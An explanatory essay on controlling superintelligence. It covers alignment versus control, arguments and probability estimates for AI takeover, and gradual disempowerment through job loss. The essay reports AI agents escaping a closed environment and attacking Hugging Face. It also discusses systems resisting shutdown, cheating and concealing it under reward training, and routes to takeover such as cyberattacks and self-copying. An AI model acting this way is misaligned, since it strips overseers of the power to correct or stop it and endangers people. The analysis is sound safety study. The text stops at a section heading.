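# Controlling Superintelligence as a Survival Problem, and the Time Left to Steer It

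## What controlling a superintelligence means and how the question arose

A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than any person, and none exists yet. Controlling one would mean remaining able to notice what it is doing, correct it and stop it. The worry that people might fail at this is about as old as the electronic computer, but for most of that time only a handful of mathematicians and philosophers shared it. Governments and the heads of AI companies began to share it only in the last few years, and in September 2026 several of those heads asked for slower development partly because of it.

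By one definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as outperforming people on most tasks. A system that excelled at intellectual work such as drafting contracts but could not do physical work such as repairing a boiler would meet the first definition but might not meet the other two. A claim that AGI has arrived therefore means little unless the definition is specified.

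Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best people at almost every intellectual task. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it a little more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence quickly. Programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most scientific and political work, so the example is better evidence that machines can surpass human ability than that they will do so quickly in every field.

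### How a model comes to exist

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers produce these weights through a process called training rather than writing them by hand. They start from random values, have the model predict the next fragment of text (a "token") in an enormous collection of documents, and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later in training, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a job is called inference.

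Developers therefore choose the documents and the grader, but they do not directly choose the aims that result and have to discover them afterwards by testing.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) put it at six operations per weight per token of text, a rule of thumb that still works for rough estimates. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes about 3 × 10²³ operations. Running a trained model, called inference, takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. A thousand-token answer from GPT-3 therefore took about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, and training the model took as much arithmetic as some 900 million such answers. Current models use much more compute for both training and inference, but training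 a leading model still occupies a great many specialised chips for a long time, while running one copy needs far fewer.

A model's weights are stored in a file. GPT-3's weights would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

### Alignment and control

Alignment and control are easy to confuse. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims match what its developers or users intend. Control is people's ability to notice what the system is doing, correct it and stop it, whatever its aims are.

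Suppose a company's board employs an adviser far cleverer than any of its members. She is aligned with the board because she wants what it wants. But the board does not control her, because its members cannot follow her reasoning well enough to tell a good plan from a bad one, all the contracts and accounts run through her, and dismissing her would sink the company. This may go well for years. If her aims drift, or if the board misjudged them when it hired her, the members will learn of it from the results, too late to do anything. Someone can also be controlled without being aligned. A thoroughly dishonest bank clerk may do little harm as long as a colleague has to countersign every payment and the manager can sack him the same afternoon.

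A perfectly aligned adviser might preserve the board's power to dismiss her if the board wanted to keep it. The board would then have that power only because she allowed it, and it would have no independent way to tell whether she was deferring to it or waiting for a chance to defy it.

OpenAI now bases a policy proposal on this distinction. In a late 2026 statement, it called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, because even with perfect alignment "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could change as safety techniques improve. OpenAI also wrote that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It wants the first test for going further to be monitorability, meaning how well people or tools can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is trying to do. MIRI focuses on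 the danger of failed alignment. It expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to have the wrong goals, and human extinction to follow.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter to them. It can be local and brief. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the closed environment they were running in and, together with many other agents, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an opinion article on the news site Common Dreams, this went on for days and nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm. Detection failed first, but OpenAI could still act against the agents once it understood what had happened. AI takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and people cannot stop them.

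### From Turing to the autumn of 2026

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, raised the question in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He supposed that once machines could think, they would soon surpass their makers, and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", but he offered no remedy.

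Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, raised a more specific concern in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He worried that a machine might act so fast, and with effects so hard to undo, that its operators could not intervene before it finished. In that case, they would need to be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. His argument that weak control makes alignment necessary still largely holds.

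I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added a feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that beat people at every such task would therefore design better machines than people can, those would design better ones again, and human ability would fall far behind in an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, Good wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (The proviso carries a lot of weight. It has people taking the machine's own advice on how to restrain it.)

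The idea had a small following for the next half-century. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote a book about it, *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the difficulty "the control problem" and divided the remedies into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape its goals. He thought the limits would be temporary at best, so a lasting solution would depend mostly on alignment.

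In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, who MIRI points out are the three most cited living scientists in the field. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The statement gave no argument and proposed no remedy, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. A second statement, in October 2025, proposed a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

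In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. A few days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking for slower improvement of AI models so that work on the risks could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it, as Common Dreams recounts. President Trump did not, and according to The Indian Express, neither did Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. These endorsements are weak evidence about the danger itself, and a company near the front may gain from a rule that holds everybody in place. But they made it harder to treat the worry as one that only outsiders hold.

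### What the strongest systems can do in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon are close together at the top of the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They have 65, 62 and 61 points, based on the gaps reported by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. All three work as agents. The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* describes Fable 5.2 as built to run for hours or days on loosely specified jobs and catch its own errors. Astera's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* reports Anthropic's claims that more than a thousand agents produced an operating system with drivers and an installer in eight days, and that agents in another experiment put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check in about 30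 hours. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity risk, its highest rating, and "high" for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The models' reliability lags behind their abilities. On a test of financial analysis with real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts and failed at least once on the rest, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers also encountered unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon, though OpenAI believes some of them missed late improvements.

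### AI that helps to build AI

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. The Indian Express uses the term only for a system that develops its own successor with no human intervention, and no laboratory claims to have one. A partial version is under way, in which a better model speeds up research, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up further. The loop will accelerate only if each gain in research speed outweighs the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

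Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Better evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems and spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* also reports METR's broader judgement that progress is about twice as fast as a year earlier, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

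The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump lowers the factor to about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main reason. That is true as far as outsiders can tell, but they cannot check the main reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Some acceleration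 therefore looks well supported, but the factor of two rests largely on METR's judgement.

METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. But models are reaching the warning thresholds that the companies themselves set. Anthropic set one at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report placed its models below that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has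 crossed the threshold, Rodriguez reports. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" for self-improvement, according to InfoCity.

If AI comes to do most AI research, the people who might want to slow it will have less time to decide. Restraint, meaning any deliberate slowing, limiting or halting of capability development, is possible only while governments and laboratories can still impose it, a period often described as a window. It therefore matters how long the window will stay open, and whether losing control is the main danger, ahead of harms that more people expect, such as job losses. If the danger is real and the time is short, companies and states would also have to work out what to agree on and how each could know that the others were complying.

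## The argument that losing control threatens human survival

People who fear losing control of superintelligence usually reason in six steps:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Those systems will pursue goals.
3. Some of the goals will differ from what people want.
4. Most goals give a system reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.
5. Systems with such reasons could win a conflict with people.
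6. People could not undo the result.

Companies already sell agents that pursue a goal for days, so the claim that people will build capable systems with goals has become easier to accept. Most of the remaining dispute is about what such systems would aim for and whether people could stop them.

The conclusion can mean extinction or something short of it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described what he means by an AI takeover in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In the text he published with Wiblin, AI systems would be in charge of Earth as people are today, and anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or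 soon afterwards if the survivors could not keep the environment habitable. But a takeover that everybody survived would still count, because people would no longer decide their own future. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) compares this with the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it.

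The six steps lead only to this kind of disempowerment. The argument for extinction also assumes that the systems would kill people or let them die. They might do so to remove a rival, or as a side effect of using land and energy for something else. They might also leave people alone, if they cared about them even slightly and could spare the resources. A probability of takeover is therefore not a probability of extinction, although public debate often treats them as the same.

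### Capable systems with goals

Machine ability is unlikely to stop at the level of the best people, because the human brain has physical limits that computers don't share. The brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Carlsmith points out that a processor can run at two billion cycles a second and a computer can fill a warehouse. MIRI adds that the Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player within three days of starting to train, without seeing any human games. Speed alone would not make a machine a good scientist, however, since it would also have to wait for experiments.

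People disagree more about how soon machines will reach that point. An undated commentary from Brookings, an American think tank, held that AI firms were not very close to building systems that could threaten people. Newer results count against that view. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano cited a benchmark of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours, of which AI systems did fewer than 2% acceptably a year ago and now do about 40%. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that a system only has to surpass enough human abilities, not all of them, to become very useful or very dangerous.

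The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, that a process can go no faster than its slowest part, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought much slower gains in ability at tasks such as chess. He concludes that nobody has given good enough evidence to expect self-improvement to keep accelerating. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research is some evidence against him, but it covers only about a year, and he could accept it and still expect the effect to fade. Much of the argument about losing control also does not depend on an explosion. Carlsmith does not assume one, and thinks that serious risk can arise from gradual progress spread over many companies. A fast rise in ability would increase the risk mainly by giving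 people less time to notice and fix failures.

In this argument, a system has a goal if it compares possible actions by their likely results and picks those that lead to a particular outcome, whether or not it feels anything. Carlsmith adds that the dangerous systems would have a realistic picture of the world, including what they could gain from power over people. In 2021 he estimated an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build such systems, assuming it was possible. The other 20% mostly reflected the chance that companies would get by with collections of narrow tools, none of which made broad plans. The agents on sale in 2026 have made that look less likely.

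Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) that planning comes with ability. He says that asking for a plan that works in the real world but was made without any attention to consequences is a bit like asking for an accurate picture of a maze from someone who has not looked at it. Carlsmith is only partly convinced, because squirrels hide nuts for the winter without doing everything else that might help them survive it, and a program can plan brilliantly inside a computer game but nowhere else.

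### Whether the goals would be wrong

Developers with good intentions can still produce a system with the wrong goal, because they may reward the wrong thing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment in which an agent was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Developers may also reward the right thing in conditions where a different goal would earn just as much. Training strengthens behaviour, so it cannot separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour during training. For example, an agent that learned to open chests with keys also picked up the goal of collecting keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

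Thorstad thinks such examples prove little about catastrophe. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give so little weight to people keeping power that another goal outweighed it. The agents with the bucket and the keys were very simple, whereas language models have absorbed a great deal of human moral reasoning. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

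That test is weak evidence. A model can give the right answer to a hypothetical question and still act differently when a task rewards doing so. Carlsmith had also described a deeper problem, which is that a system with the wrong goal would have reason to give the same reassuring answer if staying in use would help it pursue that goal. Thorstad himself calls GPT-4o far from the best model. In July 2026, much more capable agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

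Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a better case for optimism in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They point out that developers can read and change any number in a model, copy it, and test it in thousands of invented situations, while parents and employers can influence a person only through words, rewards and punishments. They also expect models to learn human values early, because people wrote nearly everything the models learn from. They put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%.

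The access they describe is a real advantage, but its value depends on whether developers can interpret the numbers and judge the behaviour, and even Thorstad accepts that current systems remain difficult to interpret. Since Belrose and Pope wrote, companies have also come to rely more on rewarding models for completing tasks. Christiano argues that this training produces models that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

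### Why a wrong goal might lead to conflict

Carlsmith distinguishes ordinary faults from power-seeking, in which a system works to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. His example of an ordinary fault is an electricity system that supplies only one of two towns during a storm. The system has the wrong goal but does not threaten anyone's future. Instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, links such faults to power-seeking. Bostrom's list of these intermediate goals includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. If more computing power would help the electricity system supply its favoured town, and being switched off would stop it from doing so, it would have reason to acquire more computers and prevent engineers from switching it off.

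Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. In a simple example, an agent can go left, to permanent shutdown, or right, to a junction that leads to any of three other outcomes. If the rewards for all four outcomes are set at random, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so going right is best three times out of four. With 99 outcomes beyond the junction, going right is best 99 times in 100. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result for environments with certain symmetries. If any assignment of rewards to outcomes is shuffled in every possible way, the best policy keeps more options open in most of the shuffled versions.

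Developers do not pick goals at random, though, and avoiding being switched off is far less extreme than taking over the world. Thorstad's main objection concerns this second point. Even if power would help with many goals, it does not follow that many agents would pursue it, or that they would pursue it until humanity was permanently powerless. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires agents with no such scruples, or with scruples too weak to stop them.

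Carlsmith anticipated part of this. Most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, even though few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company. People seek little power partly because seeking it is difficult and risky, since their rivals are about as able as they are and the law constrains everybody. A system far more capable than anyone around it could seek power with much less difficulty and risk. He concedes that training might produce systems that never consider plans for seizing power, but he suspects that this would be hard to arrange in a system that understood the world well enough to see what power would bring it. He lists this part of the argument among those most likely to mislead.

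Christiano relies less on general theory. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026) reports a September 2026 statement in which he warned that training by reward could itself encourage agents to undermine human control, seek resources and conceal what they were doing. If cheating raises an agent's score and hiding it from the grader protects that score, training reinforces both. The scruples Thorstad describes would have to survive that process. Researchers can test whether they do with experiments on real systems, but not with theorems about random rewards.

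Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, has little to do with intelligence, and need not arise in machines, which did not evolve. Carlsmith replies that some versions of this objection do not address the argument at all. Instrumental convergence requires only that a system can tell what would be useful, not that it has an instinct to dominate. In an OpenAI experiment with simulated hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for staying out of sight. A better version of the objection is that developers may find it easy to train power-seeking out of AI systems, because they can aim to remove it and evolution had no such aim.

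LeCun also thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He favours systems that plan towards objectives within built-in guardrails. If he is right about language models, the danger may come later, but it would come from systems designed to plan, and their designers would still have to get the guardrails right.

### Whether people would lose, and lose for good

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano used his second lecture to describe how AI systems might prevail, naming cyberattacks, manipulation campaigns, new kinds of weapons, and the seizure of robots and other infrastructure. He also said that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster. Carlsmith adds that copies of one system might coordinate better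 than any human group. Threats of retaliation might also fail against an opponent with no fixed location.

Soares describes a more abrupt scenario, in which a system with enough understanding of biology could hire people over the internet to make what it needed, build molecular-size machines, and kill everyone at once. Carlsmith answers that such scenarios become harder to construct without nanotechnology, biotechnology or nearly unlimited hacking. A system can be better than any person and still be far from all-powerful. It might need laboratories, money and months of experiments, and it would face governments and companies with AI systems of their own.

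Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. Electricity took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A company would be foolish to let a system run important tasks before it had proved reliable at less important ones. Companies can also use audits, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs, none of which depends on the system having good aims.

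Slow adoption would give people time, and the security measures are worth having whatever a system's motives are. But the agents in July broke into Hugging Face without anyone having given them access. Carlsmith also expects competition to weaken caution. If a pandemic were raging and an untrusted system could design a vaccine, or if a rival were using one to win elections or gain military superiority, some people would take the risk, and others would follow for fear of falling behind. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on their assumption that even the least careful company or state will hold back.

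Carlsmith thinks people might well correct the problem in time. Weaker systems would probably misbehave first, and clumsily, and alarming failures could lead to recalls, laws and treaties. High-profile accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and people have largely refrained from human cloning. But he notes that climate change is still getting worse, even though the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896. People may also think they have fixed a fault when they have only taught a system to hide it. For example, a penalty for lying may teach a system to avoid only the lies that people detect.

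Whether people could regain control after losing it depends on the kind of opponent they would have. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or stop the cleanup. A power-seeking system might copy itself onto so many machines that removing it would mean shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. If it had long-term goals, it would also have a lasting reason to keep people from regaining power. These possibilities support the claim that a completed takeover would be permanent. Smaller losses of control can be reversible, as when OpenAI regained control of its agents in July.

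### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith used a version of the argument to calculate a probability. He estimated the chance of each premise for the period up to 2070, assuming all the earlier ones were true. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be, whether or not people die out. The right-hand column below gives the overall probability if one premise were certain and the others kept his values.

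| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Overall result if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
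| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 12.8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith's own figures give 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Changing one premise is enough to produce a rise that large. If the chance that safe systems are much harder to build is 80% instead of 40%, the result doubles to 10.3%, and if it is 10%, the result falls to 1.3%. Someone who thinks that events since 2021 have shown the first two premises in the table to be true gets 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 9.9%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

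Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, which he later corrected to about 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had not both used the same premises.

Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps can understate the risk. People dislike giving any single step a probability near 100%, so every step they add pushes the result down. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%. The steps may also share a cause. Suppose that two of them each have a 40% chance, and that both happen if governments are careless and neither happens otherwise. Multiplying gives 16%, but the right answer is 40%, because whenever one happens the other does too. Carlsmith tries to avoid this by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises. This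 requires imagining that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite all the warnings, and then judging afresh what would happen next. Carlsmith would also add a percentage point or two for disasters that happen in ways the list leaves out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He and Soares expect disaster unless a good deal goes right. One can also multiply the probabilities of the conditions for survival. Suppose that survival requires alignment methods to work on systems stronger than any before them, every leading developer to use those methods, no one to steal an unsafe model, and governments to keep the peace meanwhile. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of survival is only 41%. The result depends heavily on whether one lists the conditions for disaster or for survival, and neither list is obviously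 the right one to start from.

The number of steps explains only part of the disagreement. Carlsmith also gives a version with three premises: that the capable systems become possible by 2070, that safe ones are much harder to build, and that unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. He assigns these 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares assigns them 85%, 95% and 95% and gets 77%. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for timing and kept his own other values, he would get only 6%, so they disagree mostly about how hard alignment is and whether people could contain the failures.

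### The probabilities people give

Published probabilities of catastrophe cover different events, periods and conditions. Christiano's are for takeover. In the lectures, he said the risk would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower because they will not go that fast, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. A week later, he told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. In September, according to Infobae, he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. His one-year estimate may have risen less than it appears, since "more like 10% than 1%" is imprecise.

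Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks there is about a 50% chance that superintelligence kills everyone, mostly because of what happens in the next few years to a decade. The figure reflects how little he thinks anyone knows. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, citing the British Express, reports that he used to say between 10% and 90%, could not narrow the range, and decided that the honest thing was to take the middle.

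Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk at more than 10% within the next decade, CBS News reports. He attaches no condition to that estimate, but according to Gazeta's *O engenheiro da Anthropic que alertou para o risco*, he considers the risk from existing models low and worries about AI that improves itself. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, suspected that some of this talk of risk might be marketing ahead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock-market listings. She also wondered why anyone would want to say such things, and said she would advise investors to stay away. Geoffrey Hinton has given at least two figures, both quoted by MIRI. He gave a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, in April 2024, put the existential threat at more than 50%, with no time frame.

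The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, produced much lower figures. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, debated these risks for months. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

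The institute checked the early questions in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer, while the specialists had typically expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. This weakens the low estimates of extinction risk to the extent that they assumed slow progress. It does not show that the high estimates were right, because the participants who did better on the early questions were not consistently more or less worried about extinction.

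None of these figures comes from a validated model. A weather forecaster who says 10% can check whether it rained on about one in ten such days, but Christiano says there is no quantitative model or set of comparable cases for superintelligence, so any number is subjective opinion. Survival would not refute an estimate of 10%, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check it. The people who offer figures are also not a random sample. Carlsmith admits that he and the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for worrying about it. Researchers can still test some of the premises behind these figures, above all whether training gives a system the aims its developers intended and whether the developers notice when it does not.

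## Why job losses are ranked below loss of control, and how the two connect

Job losses are the more familiar danger and probably the more likely one, yet people who worry about both usually rank loss of control higher, because it could lead to human extinction and mass unemployment would not. A society that still governs itself can also compensate people who lose their jobs and change course later, whereas one that has lost control of its AI systems may be able to do neither. Every remedy for unemployment, from benefits to a ban on replacing certain workers, depends on people still having the power to carry out their decisions.

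### Testing the ranking

Societies that can compensate people for lost jobs do not always do so. Many mining and steel towns in Britain and the United States were still poor decades after the pits and mills closed, even though their elected governments had the means to help. Some of the harm is also permanent, since someone who loses a trade at 50 cannot recover the lost years. But voters can still choose a government that treats the next town better, which they could not do after a completed AI takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. That irreversibility is a reason to rank a permanent loss of control above unemployment, though a brief, local loss of control may do less harm than a bad recession.

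One objection to comparing worst cases is that a large enough harm would outweigh any certain one, however unlikely the larger harm is. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. A harm of size C with probability p outweighs a certain harm of size J whenever p is greater than J/C. Suppose mass unemployment made the lives of a billion people a tenth worse, which we can very crudely count as losing 100 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the break-even probability is 100 million divided by 8 billion, or 1.25%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median estimate was 3% among AI specialists, which is above break-even, and 0.38% among superforecasters, which is below it. If we also count 800 billion people who might live later, the break-even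 probability drops to about 0.012%, far below both estimates.

So the objection works against anyone whose argument depends on the 800 billion. It does not work against Christiano or Hubinger, because their estimates of around 10% or more pass the threshold even if only people already alive are counted. However, a takeover that left everyone alive would have to be more likely than extinction to count for as much. The ranking also does not settle where the next million pounds should go, because governments know how to run an unemployment fund but nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence.

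Remedies for job losses require people to be in charge. A government that wants to tax AI companies and pay the proceeds to former clerks needs companies that obey it and computer systems that make the payments. But it also matters which people are in charge. If a president or a few shareholders had perfect control over superintelligent systems, the former clerks might still get nothing. They need some influence over whoever decides, and losing their jobs could weaken that influence.

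### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how job losses could lead to loss of control. People steer large institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also without trying to, because institutions depend on their work and cooperation. A state that ruins its workforce loses its tax revenue, and one whose soldiers and officials refuse to cooperate cannot enforce its laws. If AI did the work instead, states and firms would have less reason to look after people, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

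A firm that kept people in jobs that AI did more cheaply would lose business to firms that replaced them. Most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages, so as wages shrank, their spending would matter less and companies would cater to them less. Managers would also leave more of the buying, hiring and investing to AI, because having a person check every decision would slow the firm down.

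Groups whose beliefs stopped them from working and feeding themselves did not last, so the beliefs that spread were mostly compatible with staying alive. This check on culture weakens once people's work is no longer needed, just as AI systems begin to produce much of what people read and watch. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people who work with AI may get into the habit of producing work that departs from their own values. If they still outcompete people who work without it, the economy rewards them for it.

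The state would collect its revenue from AI companies instead of wages, and it could staff its offices with AI. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, compares this with countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments do not need their citizens' labour and so, it argues, have little incentive to serve them. The paper overstates this by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf monarchies spend a lot of oil money on their citizens but give them little say in government, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway also has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil. This gives some support to *Position*'s recommendation that governments pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) argues more broadly that democracy has been historically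 rare and grew out of unusual conditions, which may not last.

Losses in one area can deepen losses in another. If wages vanished, the state could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on the state for everything when it had less need of them. The payments would be easier to cut and harder to win back if the owners also had the money to shape politics, and if AI-made culture had persuaded many voters that handing over decisions was sensible. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but people who lost these payments might not have that option.

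### Whether everyone would lose power, or only most people

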